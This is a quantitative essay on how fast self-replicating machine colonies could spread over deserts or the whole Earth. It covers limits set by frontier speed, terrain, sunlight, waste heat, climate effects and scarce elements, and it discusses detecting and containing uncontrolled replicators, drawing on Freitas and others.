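The Sahara covers about 9.2 million square kilometres. A colony that starts with one square kilometre and doubles every six months would need about 23 doublings, or 11.6 years, to cover an area that size if nothing limited its spread. If the colony were a disc, its radius would then be about 1,710 kilometres. Its edge would have to advance 500 kilometres during the last six-month doubling, an average of 2.7 kilometres a day.

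If the edge can move at most one kilometre a day, exponential growth ends at a radius of about 530 kilometres, just under ten years after the start. The edge then needs another 3.2 years to cover the remaining distance, for a total of about 13 years. The last doubling takes more than 16 months instead of six. A lower top speed has a much bigger effect:

| Top speed of the edge | Radius when exponential growth ends | Time to cover the Sahara |
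|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 11.6 years |
| 1 km a day | 527 km | 13.1 years |
| 100 m a day | 53 km | 52 years |
| 10 m a day | 5.3 km | 470 years |

Faster copying helps less and less once the edge is the limit. At one kilometre a day, the times are:

| Doubling time | Time without a speed limit | Time at 1 km a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.6 years | 13.1 years |
| 3 months | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
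| 10 days | 7.6 months | 4.9 years |
| 1 day | 23 days | 4.7 years |

A colony that doubles every day would finish only about three months sooner than one that doubles every ten days.

At one kilometre a day, auxons that doubled every three months would need about 13 years to cover North America instead of eight, even if they started in the middle of a disc-shaped continent.

Bass describes a smaller project, a colony covering a little more than a tenth of the Sahara, or about a million square kilometres. Its radius would be roughly 560 kilometres, and a top speed of one kilometre a day would barely delay the project.

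### Moving panels or power to the edge

One kilometre a day would be very fast for a front of heavy equipment. The glass, silicon and aluminium panel estimated earlier weighs 10.6 kilograms per square metre. If the colony made its panels in the interior, it would have to haul about 10,600 tonnes of them across each kilometre of its edge every day to cover the new land, roughly the load of one long freight train. At a radius of 527 kilometres the edge is 3,300 kilometres long, so the colony would need more than 3,000 such trains a day for the panels alone.

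Moving this freight takes little energy. Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* gives 0.82 MJ to move a tonne one kilometre by truck and 0.22 MJ by electric rail. If production is spread evenly over a disc, the average distance to the edge is a third of the radius, or about 570 kilometres when the colony fills the Sahara. Trucking a square metre of panel that far takes 5 MJ, compared with about 340 MJ to make it. Building enough roads, loading yards and vehicles is harder.

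Alternatively, machines at the edge could make the panels from the dirt beneath them, using power from the interior. If the edge advanced one kilometre a day, this would take nearly 4 gigawatts for each kilometre of edge, the output of about four large power stations. Going by Binder's figures, a 500-kilometre power line in a system with batteries would add about 0.24 MJ per watt to the roughly 10 MJ per watt needed to make the glass panel, so it would hardly slow growth. Distance matters much more for the one-year plastic film, because the film takes little energy to make. With batteries, its payback time rises from 4.3 days on site to 7.2 days at 500 kilometres and 28 days at 3,000 kilometres.

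The auxons run only on the ceramic track grid, according to Freitas and Merkle, so the colony's edge cannot advance faster than the colony extends the grid. At one kilometre a day, robots would have to add a row of one-metre squares every 86 seconds, day and night, and each metre of edge would need 2 kilometres of new track a day. If each 8-metre kiln could fire 8 metres of track a day, supplying one metre of edge would take 250 kilns, or 25 if the edge advanced 100 metres a day.

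### Many seeds, roads and rail guns

Well-separated seeds postpone the change to slower growth, as Freitas and Merkle point out, because each colony has its own edge and can stay small. The number of seeds needed to avoid the limit altogether is

N = (final radius of a single colony / radius when exponential growth ends)²

For the Sahara, 11 evenly spaced seeds are enough if the machines spread at one kilometre a day. At 100 metres a day the number is about 1,050, and at 10 metres a day it is about 105,000.

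The first colony could build the other seeds, but it would have to send them out early or make them large. A seed the size of NASA's lunar factory would cover just over 0.01 square kilometres. At six months per doubling, it would need six or seven doublings, or more than three years, to reach one square kilometre, the starting size in the Sahara example.

Roads and railways offer another way to get past the limit, because a narrow line can advance faster than a whole front. In 1869 an American railway crew laid 16 kilometres of track in a day, although other workers had already levelled the route. Suppose a colony builds roads 100 kilometres apart and delivers machines all along them. The machines then spread into each strip from both sides and have to cover only 50 kilometres, which takes about 500 days at 100 metres a day. Roads could therefore bring the total for the Sahara down from 52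 years towards the 11.6 years that copying alone requires.

In one lunar design that Freitas and Merkle describe, two central rails lengthen as the factories multiply, so that robots can reach distant mining sites faster and exchange goods with other factories. To build a second factory, the first lays the rail and foundation, installs the early modules and solar arrays, and then adds the rest.

Chirikjian's design for a lunar factory, which Freitas and Merkle also cover, includes electromagnetic rail guns that could send copied factories to distant parts of the Moon. Because the Moon has no air to slow a projectile, a load thrown 100 kilometres would leave the gun at about 400 metres a second and hit the ground at the same speed. The load would need a rocket to land softly, or parts tough enough to survive the impact.

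### Machines that travel on the wind

The fastest spread in the literature applies to nanoreplicators that drift through the air. Freitas estimates the minimum time for them to reach the whole surface of the Earth as

t ≥ (1/v) × √(4πR² / N)

Here R is the radius of the Earth, v the machines' speed and N the number of evenly spaced release sites. The expression under the square root is the area that machines from each site have to cover. He takes v as 10 metres a second, about the average wind speed. For a single site the formula gives 26 days, which he rounds to a month.

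| Release sites | Distance between sites | Minimum time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |
| 10 billion | 200 m | 20 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 20 m | 2 seconds |

Using a hundred times as many starting sites would cut the time to a tenth. Freitas concludes that travel time alone would not prevent very fast spread if somebody first delivered machines to enough places. He also suggests that very sophisticated machines could join into larger craft and fly at 100 to 1,000 metres a second.

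Only machines the size of dust could realistically spread at the speed of the wind. In still air, a speck two micrometres across sinks about a quarter of a millimetre per second, so it would take more than a year to fall 10 kilometres, and the wind can carry it a long way before it lands. Wind could not keep an auxon or a furnace aloft. A speck would also carry everything it needs to copy itself, whereas a single auxon is useless without the rest of its colony. Freitas notes that machines unable to fly would take much longer to spread.

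Even for specks, copying may take longer than travelling on the wind. A speck two micrometres across covers about three trillionths of a square metre. Its descendants would have to double 38 times to cover one square metre and about 85 times to cover all the land on Earth. Freitas estimates that such specks would need 3 to 15 hours of sunshine per copy, which means roughly one doubling a day. At that rate, copying would take nearly three months, compared with one month for the journey. The wind would also spread the specks unevenly and drop many into the sea, and rain usually clears fine dust from the lower air within a week or two.

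### Slopes, sand, water and missing elements

Uneven ground would slow a front of heavy machines, which the disc calculation ignores. NASA's factory needs a level platform. On a slope that rises 5 metres in every 100, levelling a platform 120 metres across means moving a layer of earth averaging 75 centimetres deep, 30 times as much as the inch of dirt that the auxons dig for materials. Small units avoid most of this work. On the same slope, levelling each one-metre square separately would move a layer averaging only 6 millimetres deep, and a raised grid like the auxons' could follow the slope without any levelling.

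Mountains would leave gaps in the colony but would not delay the rest of it much, because its edge can go around them on both sides. An edge moving at one kilometre a day would reach the far side of a round block of mountains 200 kilometres across about 57 days later than it would over open ground.

Sand seas cover roughly a quarter of the Sahara, and small dunes there can move tens of metres a year, enough to bury panels and tracks. Airborne dust is a more widespread problem, and in dusty deserts uncleaned panels commonly lose around 0.5% of their output per day. After six months without cleaning, they would produce about 40% of their original output, which would badly slow a colony that doubled every six months. Weekly cleaning would keep the average loss below 2%. With one auxon for every 10 square metres, each would have to clean less than 1.5 square metres a day, but the colony would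 need a method that used little or no water.

Deserts also have flash floods. Bass reports that Lackner and Wendt imagined a rainstorm washing out part of the track and would have sent the auxons over an elevated detour. Such a detour would work for local damage, but a wide river would need a bridge, and a colony of land machines could not spread beyond its continent unless someone shipped a seed to another.

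The composition of the ground also varies, and some dunes, such as those of quartz or gypsum, lack elements the colony needs. Freitas expects the uneven distribution of sunlight and elements to make copying rates vary from place to place and to limit them in many environments. A colony with good roads could bring in what the ground lacks. The glass panel needs only 0.2 kilograms of aluminium per square metre, and trucking that much aluminium 500 kilometres takes less than 0.1 MJ. Poor ground would be a much greater obstacle for isolated machines, which would have to find everything they need where they land.

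### How living things spread

Ecologists find the same pattern in living populations. According to *Answers to Exercise 27* (2020), a teaching handout on how species expand their range, the radius of the range increases steadily with time in a model that treats space and time as continuous. In the standard version for animals that wander at random, the edge moves at

v = 2√(rD)

where r is the growth rate and D measures how far individuals wander. Doubling the growth rate raises the speed by only 41%.

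Bacteria on a laboratory plate are an extreme example. A cell that divided every 20 minutes in rich broth would have descendants weighing nearly 5,000 tonnes after a day if they all kept dividing at that rate. A colony on a plate is typically only a few millimetres across after a day, because cells in the middle run short of food and only those near the edge keep growing quickly.

Measured speeds at which populations spread across land are far below one kilometre a day. Pollen records suggest that trees returned north after the last ice age at about 100 to 1,000 metres a year. Cane toads, released in Australia in 1935, advanced at about 10 kilometres a year at first and around 50 in recent decades. At 50 kilometres a year, a machine colony that doubled every six months would need about 40 years to cover the Sahara. Machines could exceed these speeds by using trucks and railways, but they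 would also have to build factories as they advanced, which could slow them.

Bass compares the auxons to kudzu, an Asian vine that has overrun parts of the American South. A kudzu stem can grow about 30 centimetres in a day and perhaps 20 metres in a season. At that seasonal rate, it would take more than 80,000 years to grow from the centre of the Sahara to its edge. Kudzu spread widely in the United States largely because people planted it in many places at once. In the 1930s and 1940s, the government supplied farmers with tens of millions of seedlings to control soil erosion.

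## Limits set by a planet's sunlight, heat and elements

A colony that crossed every slope, river and sand sea would eventually run out of open land. It would then be collecting all the sunlight it could, so its output would stop rising no matter how fast the machines could copy themselves. Heat or a shortage of some element might stop its growth earlier.

### The gray lichen calculation

Lichens, which are partnerships of algae and fungi, are among the first living things to settle on bare stone, and some etch their way a centimetre into it. Freitas imagined a microscopic replicator that would do something similar, building itself from the silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen in rock. He called it a gray lichen. He was worried that someone might grow a huge population on bare rock and then turn it against living things. Since rock supplies plenty of material, he expected energy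 to limit the growth, and calculated as follows:

1. The machines cover all the land on Earth and receive 400 watts of visible sunlight per square metre for eight hours a day.
2. They convert 30% of it, which gives 120 watts per square metre while the Sun shines, or 40 watts averaged over day and night.
3. Over all the land, this comes to 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 300 times the world's present energy use.
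4. At 100 MJ per kilogram, that power can make at most 6 × 10⁷ kilograms of machines per second, or 60,000 tonnes.
5. At this rate, the machines would take about 2.6 years to reach 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, Freitas's estimate for the mass of all living things.

The result is about 34 kilograms per square metre of land, or roughly the top centimetre of rock. Freitas chose this mass for comparison, and the machines could exceed it.

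Freitas gives a range of 100 to 400 watts per square metre for visible light at noon on a clear day, and his estimate assumes 400 watts for eight hours a day everywhere, including Antarctica. At 100 watts, the conversion would take more than ten years. The estimate is optimistic but not absurd, because it implies an average output of 40 watts per square metre, which a good panel would deliver in a sunny desert.

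The energy per kilogram is much less certain. The 100 MJ figure is for carbon-rich products, but a machine made largely of oxides could leave much of its oxygen in place. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the time would fall from 2.6 years to about three months. At the 3,800 to 15,000 MJ that Freitas and Merkle calculated for their early molecular assembler, it would rise to between 100 and 400 years. The calculation shows how sunlight limits the rate, but 2.6 years is not a firm minimum.

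### Machines that bury one another

Freitas's rate applies only once machines cover all the land. For machines the size of dust, leaving out the earlier growth makes little difference. A single layer of specks two micrometres across would weigh less than 3 grams per square metre, or about 400 million tonnes over all the land, which is less than 0.01% of the final mass. Specks that doubled daily could reach 400 million tonnes in about three months if they spread well enough. A front of heavy machines could take decades or centuries to cover the same ground, so assuming full coverage leaves out most of the time they would need.

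Once the machines cover the ground, extra ones only shade those below. Freitas analysed this effect for airborne specks that would build themselves from gases in the air rather than from rock. When the combined shadow of the specks equals the area of the Earth, the population stops growing exponentially and instead adds a constant mass per second. For specks two micrometres across, this "opacity brake", as Freitas called it, would begin when their total mass reached about 1.4 billion tonnes. By then they would have used only 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere.

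He estimated that specks about a quarter as wide, once dense enough to block one another's sunlight, would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon. Finishing in 72 days would require about 27 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, day and night. The specks convert 10% of the light falling on half their surface, so even at the top of the atmosphere, where sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre, they could collect only about 17 watts per square metre. Using up the remaining carbon would therefore take nearly four months.

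The gray lichen calculation already uses a constant rate, so it doesn't count the same sunlight twice. But it leaves out the problem of transport between the top of the growing layer, where the light arrives, and the rock underneath. If the machines added each new layer on top, about 12,000 layers of idle machines would eventually separate the working ones from their raw material. If they built new layers underneath, the sunlit machines would have to send power down through the stack.

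Neither job takes much energy over one centimetre. Lifting 34 kilograms of material that far takes about 3 joules. But the machines would need a system like a factory's wires or a plant's roots and vessels, and Freitas does not describe one. Without it, independent specks would probably stall after covering the rock a few layers deep, except where wind or rain exposed fresh stone.

A stalled layer of machines could still do great harm. Freitas pointed out that dust settling on the ground could deprive plants of light without darkening the sky. How soon plants were harmed would depend on how long the machines took to cover the land once, which might be months. Converting the top centimetre of rock would add little to the damage.

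### The heat limit for machines that eat living matter

Heat plays the main part in Freitas's analysis of machines that feed on plants and animals. They would burn much of their food for energy and release the heat at the Earth's surface. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so its temperature rises until the outgoing heat equals the incoming heat:

P(machines) + P(sunlight) = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

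Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas sets it at 0.97 and the sunlight at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no machines, the equation gives a temperature of 281 kelvins, or about 8 °C.

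He then assumes that the machines have already converted half the living world and asks how quickly they could double once more to convert the other half. If the last doubling releases E joules, the shortest time that keeps the planet at temperature T or below is

t = E / (4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴ − P(sunlight))

His results depend strongly on how much energy the machines use per kilogram:

| Average temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
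|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | about 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 227 °C | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |

Above 100 °C, water boils, including the water in living things, and the machines could no longer use chemistry that works in water. Near 227 °C, wood can catch fire. The right-hand column is for machines that would waste almost no energy as they build, and Freitas knew of no design that would come close to that efficiency.

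The heat limit begins to slow the machines long before the last doubling. In Freitas's example, they copy themselves in 100 seconds, use 100 MJ per kilogram and keep the planet at or below 27 °C. To stay within that temperature, they can release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which they reach at a total mass of only 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. From then on, they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The 17 remaining doublings together take about twice as long as the last one (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), or roughly seven months.

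Freitas's well-known estimate of 20 months for the whole conversion, with 4 °C of warming, is too short. In his own table, 20 months is the time for the last doubling, and the whole heat-limited phase would take about 40 months.

A larger error works in the opposite direction. The times in the table require E to be 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ per kilogram of the living world. But Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire living world would release only about 10²³ joules, so machines using it as fuel could not release five times that much.

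The mismatch arises because 100 MJ is the energy needed per kilogram of finished machine, and most living matter would not become machines. Freitas assumes that at most 23% of it could, which is its carbon content. The last doubling would build half of that, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, and release about 6 × 10²² joules. With this figure, if warming is limited to 4 °C, the last doubling would take about ten weeks and the heat-limited phase would last about four and a half months. The machines could also use sunlight, but this would add little heat.

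The equation is too simple to predict the temperature accurately. It leaves out the reflection of about 30% of sunlight and the greenhouse effect, which partly cancel out, as well as feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. By common estimates, about a quarter of the power in Freitas's 4 °C case would eventually warm the Earth by 4 °C, although the oceans would delay much of the warming for decades.

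Freitas calculated that 10²³ joules spread evenly through the oceans and the top kilometre of land would warm them by only about 0.01 °C, but he argued that the heat would stay near the machines because still air conducts heat badly. Consuming the living world in six months would produce a temperature difference of about 4 °C across a one-centimetre layer of still air. Doing it in three hours would raise the difference to 7,000 °C, though he conceded that air that hot would not stay still. Local heating is a better reason to expect a speed limit than the average global temperature rise, because machines working that fast would burn the living matter they feed on before they could use it.

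### How sun-powered machines change the climate

Rock contains little fuel, so a replicator that feeds on it and runs on sunlight mostly avoids the limit set by heat. The gray lichens' 6 × 10¹⁵ watts would come from sunlight that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. If that power were new heat, Freitas's equation would give 2.4 °C of warming. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) likewise treats heat from renewable energy as already part of the Earth's balance. The machines would also store some of the energy, because silicon made from quartz holds at least 30 MJ per kilogram until it combines with oxygen again.

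The machines would warm the planet if they were darker than the ground they covered. According to the satellite record described in *Evaluation of MODIS-derived estimates of the albedo over the Atacama Desert*, the Sahara and Arabia reflect more than 35% of sunlight on average. Other dry regions, including the Gobi and central Australia, reflect 15 to 35%.

Solar panels reflect less sunlight than bright sand. At the site studied in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies*, the desert reflected 38% of sunlight and the solar field 17%. *A mosaic of microclimates*, a review of research on solar sites, cites a fall from 31% to 20% in Arizona. It also cites a satellite survey of 116 sites where the average fall was only 1.6 percentage points, with the largest falls in deserts. Many of those sites were on cropland or grassland,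 which is darker than bright sand, and the satellite probably averaged the panels with the gaps between them.

In a desert that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a fall in the surface's reflectivity from 38% to 17% adds 42 watts per square metre to the heat it absorbs, about as much power as a good solar panel of the same area delivers as electricity.

A solar farm that sends its power to a distant city removes energy from its own site. Climate modellers often account for this by adding the share of sunlight a panel converts to electricity to the share it reflects. A panel that reflects 10% and converts 20% then has an effective reflectivity of 30%, so it can cool dark ground but warm bright sand. *Photovoltaic drives 100× carbon reduction and albedo-driven cooling exceeding forestation* uses this measure and finds that the effect depends strongly on how dry,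 and therefore how bright, the original land was. A replicator colony would lose most of this cooling because it would use most of its power on site, where nearly all the electricity would turn back into heat.

In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulate solar panels on a scale that a large colony might reach. Their model includes the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation.

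| | 20% of the Sahara covered | 50% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 91 TW | 218 TW |
| Average warming worldwide | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara | 0.1 mm a day | 0.4 mm a day |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7% | 5.3% |

A terawatt (TW) is 10¹² watts, and the world uses about 18 TW. In the simulations, the dark panels heat the air, which rises and draws in moisture. The added rain lets plants grow, and the plants darken the ground further. *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (Li et al.) reports a similar feedback, but only small effects in other deserts.

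Lu and colleagues estimate that the plants could also shade the panels enough to cut their output by 5% at the smaller size and 13% at the larger. Robots could cut back the plants, but they could not prevent the extra cloud, which would reduce output further. The simulations in *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation* show less sunlight reaching panels in North Africa itself, as well as in southern Europe, India and several other regions.

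In Lu and colleagues' model, the effects reach far beyond the desert. The tropical rain belt shifts, the Amazon becomes drier and tropical cyclones become more active near some coasts. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), an earlier account of the simulations, compares the results with traces of the wetter, greener Sahara of about 6,000 years ago and finds broad agreement. This gives some support to the pattern, but not to the exact temperatures. The model leaves out changes in desert dust, which reflects sunlight and fertilises the Amazon.

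The simulation probably underestimates the warming a colony would cause, because it treats the electricity as if it had left the planet. Releasing 218 TW as heat would add about 0.4 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth. At the usual estimate of about 0.8 °C of eventual warming per watt per square metre, this would add roughly 0.3 °C to the simulated 0.39 °C.

Covering all the land would have a much larger effect. If it reduced the average reflectivity of the land from about 25% to 17%, the planet would absorb roughly 4 more watts per square metre. That is about as much as it would gain from doubling carbon dioxide, which climate scientists expect to cause around 3 °C of warming. The estimate is rough because it ignores changes in clouds and snow.

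None of this would stop the machines, since furnaces and glass panels can tolerate a few degrees of warming, but people might still want to limit a colony's size to protect the climate. Designers could offset the darkening with white surfaces that reflect 80% of sunlight. In the bright desert measured above, each square metre of panels would need about half a square metre of white ground. The colony would have to keep this ground clean and could not use it for panels.

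### The waste-heat ceiling for nuclear power

A colony with fission or fusion reactors could keep growing after it ran out of sunlit land, but it would release heat that the planet would not otherwise receive. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) counts nearly all the energy such machines consume as waste heat, because even useful work ends up as heat. Solar power stations in orbit would have the same effect if they beamed down energy from sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

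*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* puts this heat's current contribution to global warming at 0.012 °C, about a hundredth of the effect of greenhouse gases. It becomes dangerous after a few doublings. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) calculates that 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would warm the planet by 7 °C and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts by 12 °C. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, set a lower ceiling of about 10¹⁵ watts to protect the climate, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines an extreme ceiling, the "Kelvin Limit", as the point at which waste heat brings the surface to the boiling point of water. By Freitas's equation, that would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

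| Ceiling | Heat released | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's limit for the climate | 10¹⁵ W | 6 |
| 7 °C of warming | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 9 |
| 12 °C of warming | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10 |
| Surface at 100 °C | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 14 |

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* estimates that the planet would reach 12 °C of warming in 2370 if energy use grew by 2% a year. An industry that doubled every year would reach the same power use in about ten years. The true ceilings on power use are probably lower, because the calculation holds the planet's reflectivity and emissivity constant and so leaves out the feedbacks that amplify warming.

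Ordinary rock contains enough uranium for a colony to reach these limits. With breeder reactors, each kilogram of rock could yield about 200 MJ of heat, so the top centimetre of all land could yield about 10²⁴ joules. Releasing that much heat without exceeding Freitas's ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts would take more than 30 years, however quickly the machines could copy themselves.

Nanomachines typically use about 10 million watts per cubic metre, so Freitas calculated that his ceiling would allow only about 100 million tonnes of them to run at once, or 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. He argued that giant sunshades in orbit could not raise the ceiling, because they would devastate plant life without cooling the surface much. This seems too pessimistic for waste heat near the ceiling. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so blocking 1% of it would offset slightly more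 than 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat. Freitas's objection would be much stronger if the shades had to offset 20 times as much heat, because they would then have to block about a fifth of the sunlight.

### When the world runs short of an element

The elements a machine needs also limit how many machines can be built from known deposits. Damon Binder compared the amounts of each element required for his one-year plastic solar film with world reserves, the deposits that miners can extract profitably today. The table uses his figures for the version with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the average power at which the film would use up the reserves.

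| Element | Needed for 100 TW | World reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 million tonnes | at most 0.19 million tonnes | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 million tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 million tonnes | 6 million tonnes | about 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 million tonnes | 140 million tonnes | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes | about 1,100 TW |
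| Lead | 6.1 million tonnes | 95 million tonnes | about 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 million tonnes | 87,000 million tonnes | about 3,200 TW |

Covering all land with the film would produce about 6,000 TW, the same as Freitas's figure for the gray lichens, because both calculations assume an average of 40 watts per square metre. Binder writes that caesium and iodine run short at around 100 TW and tin near 1,000 TW, while copper becomes a constraint only after the film covers most of the land. Judging by his own numbers, copper would run short much earlier, as the reserves would be gone when the film covered less than a fifth of the land. Even the world's estimated copper resources, which also include deposits not yet worth mining, would last only until it covered about 28%.

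Forethought says its interview with Binder covers why a scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier". Reserves grow when miners find new deposits or accept poorer ore, and designers can replace some elements. Binder thinks the film could work without caesium, and aluminium can replace most of the copper. Iodine is harder to avoid in this type of cell. The sea contains thousands of times more iodine than the known reserves, but the iodine is so dilute that one square metre of film would need all of it from about 40 tonnes of sea water.

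Supplying caesium and iodine fast enough may be a bigger problem than the total amount available. They would run out after world energy use had doubled only about twice, and the film system might double in weeks, so mines and sea-water plants would have to expand just as quickly. Recycling would also be essential, because each film lasts only a year. At 100 TW, the system would contain 9.1 million tonnes of iodine. If recyclers failed to recover 10% of it each year, the losses would equal today's reserves in about seven years.

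A colony that used only common elements would avoid nearly all of these shortages. The glass, silicon and aluminium panel estimated earlier needs no iodine, caesium, tin, nickel or lead, and with aluminium wiring it needs no copper. Each square metre of panel contains about 4 kilograms of silicon, most of it in the glass, and 0.2 kilograms of aluminium. Its cells contain only milligrams of boron and phosphorus. The top inch of average ground under that square metre contains 11 kilograms of silicon and 3.3 kilograms of aluminium.

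Sodium would run short before the panel's other main ingredients. Glassmakers add it to make sand melt at a lower temperature, and 10 kilograms of window glass contains about a kilogram of it, roughly as much as the inch of dirt below the panel. The colony could dig a little deeper, collect salt from dry lakes or the sea, or use a hotter furnace to make glass with less sodium. It could then cover all the open land with panels before any of their main ingredients ran out.

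## Detecting, stopping and preventing uncontrolled copying

The physical limits described so far would still allow a very large population, so anyone who wanted a smaller one would have to stop the growth themselves. This gets harder with every doubling. If a colony of auxons starts with the 700 robots that fit on a football field and doubles every six months, a clearance crew would have to remove about three robots a day to hold it at that size. If the crew waited five years, it would have to remove about 2,700 a day to stop further growth, and after ten years about 2.8 million a day.

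### How much warning a doubling time allows

If people discover a growing population at a fraction s of its final size and it doubles every T, the time left is

warning time = T × log₂(1/s)

At 1% of the final size, log₂(100) is 6.6, so the population is less than seven doublings from the end.

| Share of final size at discovery | Doublings left | Doubling in 100 seconds | Doubling in 10 days | Doubling in 6 months |
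|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 11 minutes | 66 days | 3.3 years |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 28 minutes | 5.5 months | 8.3 years |
| One billionth | 29.9 | 50 minutes | 10 months | 15 years |

A survey that can detect a population a thousand times smaller gives ten more doublings of warning. That is five years if the machines double every six months, but only 17 minutes if they double every 100 seconds. A defence against machines that fast would have to work automatically.

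Growth often slows in its later stages, which leaves more time to stop it. For example, Freitas's machines copy themselves every 100 seconds, but the heat limit stretches their last 17 doublings from 28 minutes to about seven months. A desert colony can also be slowed by how fast its edge can advance. If the edge can advance one kilometre a day and the colony doubles every six months, it takes 4.9 years to grow from 1% of the Sahara to all of it, instead of the 3.3 years it would take with no limit on the edge's speed.

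If a clean-up crew destroys 99% of the machines, the rest need only 6.6 doublings to restore the population. If the machines were free-living specks, the crew would have to find every one. A stray auxon is much less dangerous because it cannot copy itself without the rest of its colony.

### What surveys could find

Freitas claims that every scenario he examined appears to permit early detection if someone is monitoring for it. He recommends satellites that continuously scan the Earth for unusual heat from machines that eat living matter. Heat scans would work less well for sun-powered machines on rock, which release little extra heat.

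Freitas proposes detecting rock-eating replicators, which he calls gray lichens, through a continuous census of samples from the land surface. He expects machines made of minerals to be easy to tell apart from both rock grains and microbes, which number about 30 million per cubic centimetre of ordinary topsoil by his figures.

Freitas does not work out how large the census would have to be. One sample per square kilometre would mean about 150 million samples each time. If the machines were specks two micrometres across and their number doubled daily, a population large enough to cover one square kilometre would need only 27 more days to cover all the land, so inspectors would have to repeat the census at least every week or two. If the wind had spread that population evenly over the land, there would be about 2,000 machines per square metre, and an inspector would have to check some 150 million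 microbes in the top centimetre of soil to find one machine. Automated laboratories might manage this, but Freitas's statement that a census would "almost certainly" give early warning needs more support than he provides.

Full-sized machines are far easier to find. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, so their pictures would show a colony the size of a football field. A colony that size would still need about 30 doublings to cover the Sahara, which would take 15 years if it doubled every six months.

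Freitas is too optimistic about how easily thermometers could detect methane-eating machines on the seabed. He calculates that 20,000 tonnes of them, spread over the whole ocean floor, would release enough heat to create a temperature difference of 1 °C across 100 metres of water. That is only 0.005 watts per square metre. According to the same paper, the Earth's interior supplies ten times as much heat, which should then create a difference of 10 °C, but the deep sea shows no such difference. Freitas assumes still water, whereas currents carry the heat away much faster. Thermometers would therefore detect the machines only at a much larger total mass.

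### How many defenders it takes

After detection, somebody has to remove the machines. Freitas gives a condition for holding a population constant with defensive machines that do not copy themselves:

M(defenders) ≥ (t / τ) × M(replicators)

Let τ be the replication time and t the time one defender needs to find and disable one replicator. If both kinds of machine weigh the same, the replicators add their own mass in new copies every τ, while the defenders remove their own mass every t. With a replication time of one day and a removal time of one hour, one tonne of defenders can keep 24 tonnes of replicators from increasing. If replication takes only 100 seconds and removal still takes an hour, it takes 36 tonnes of defenders to keep one tonne of replicators from increasing.

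In the NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath describe a similar idea, "predator" machines that would either attack one kind of replicator or dismantle any unfamiliar machine they met. They argue that a linear supply of predators can control exponentially growing prey if destruction is much faster than copying. By Freitas's formula, this works only if the predators start early enough. In the one-hour example, a tonne of predators would shrink a population of 10 tonnes, but a population of 30 tonnes would keep growing.

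The removal time also rises during the clean-up, because defenders spend longer searching for each replicator as replicators become rare. A force that can hold a population steady may therefore be unable to eliminate it. Replicators that repair themselves, or that people guard, also take longer to remove and require more defenders.

To clear self-copying specks from the air, Freitas proposes launching 88,000 tonnes of tiny machines from a million sites to drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. In his example, the specks copy themselves every 46 minutes and go from covering 1% of the sky to covering all of it in about 3.5 hours. The nets would therefore arrive late, but Freitas expects them to catch up because the specks would by then be shading one another and multiplying more slowly. The plan requires someone to have built and stored the nets in advance, using technology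 about as advanced as the specks.

### The argument of May 2000

The programmer Hal Finney published the first detailed criticism of Freitas's paper within days, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. He praised the paper's numbers but not its strategic conclusions. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the 20-month scenario makes no sense. The machines would take that long only if they copied themselves slowly enough to keep global warming below the level that climate scientists would notice at once. But people would notice the missing forests and cities long before they noticed 4 °C of warming, so the machines would gain nothing by being slow.

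Robert Bradbury, one of the paper's reviewers, agreed in *Re*, a reply posted the next day (Bradbury, 2000). He said that the paper was meant to define limits and that a more realistic account of how the machines would advance would have been much more complicated. Finney's objection therefore stands, and the 20 months are not a forecast of how much warning people would have.

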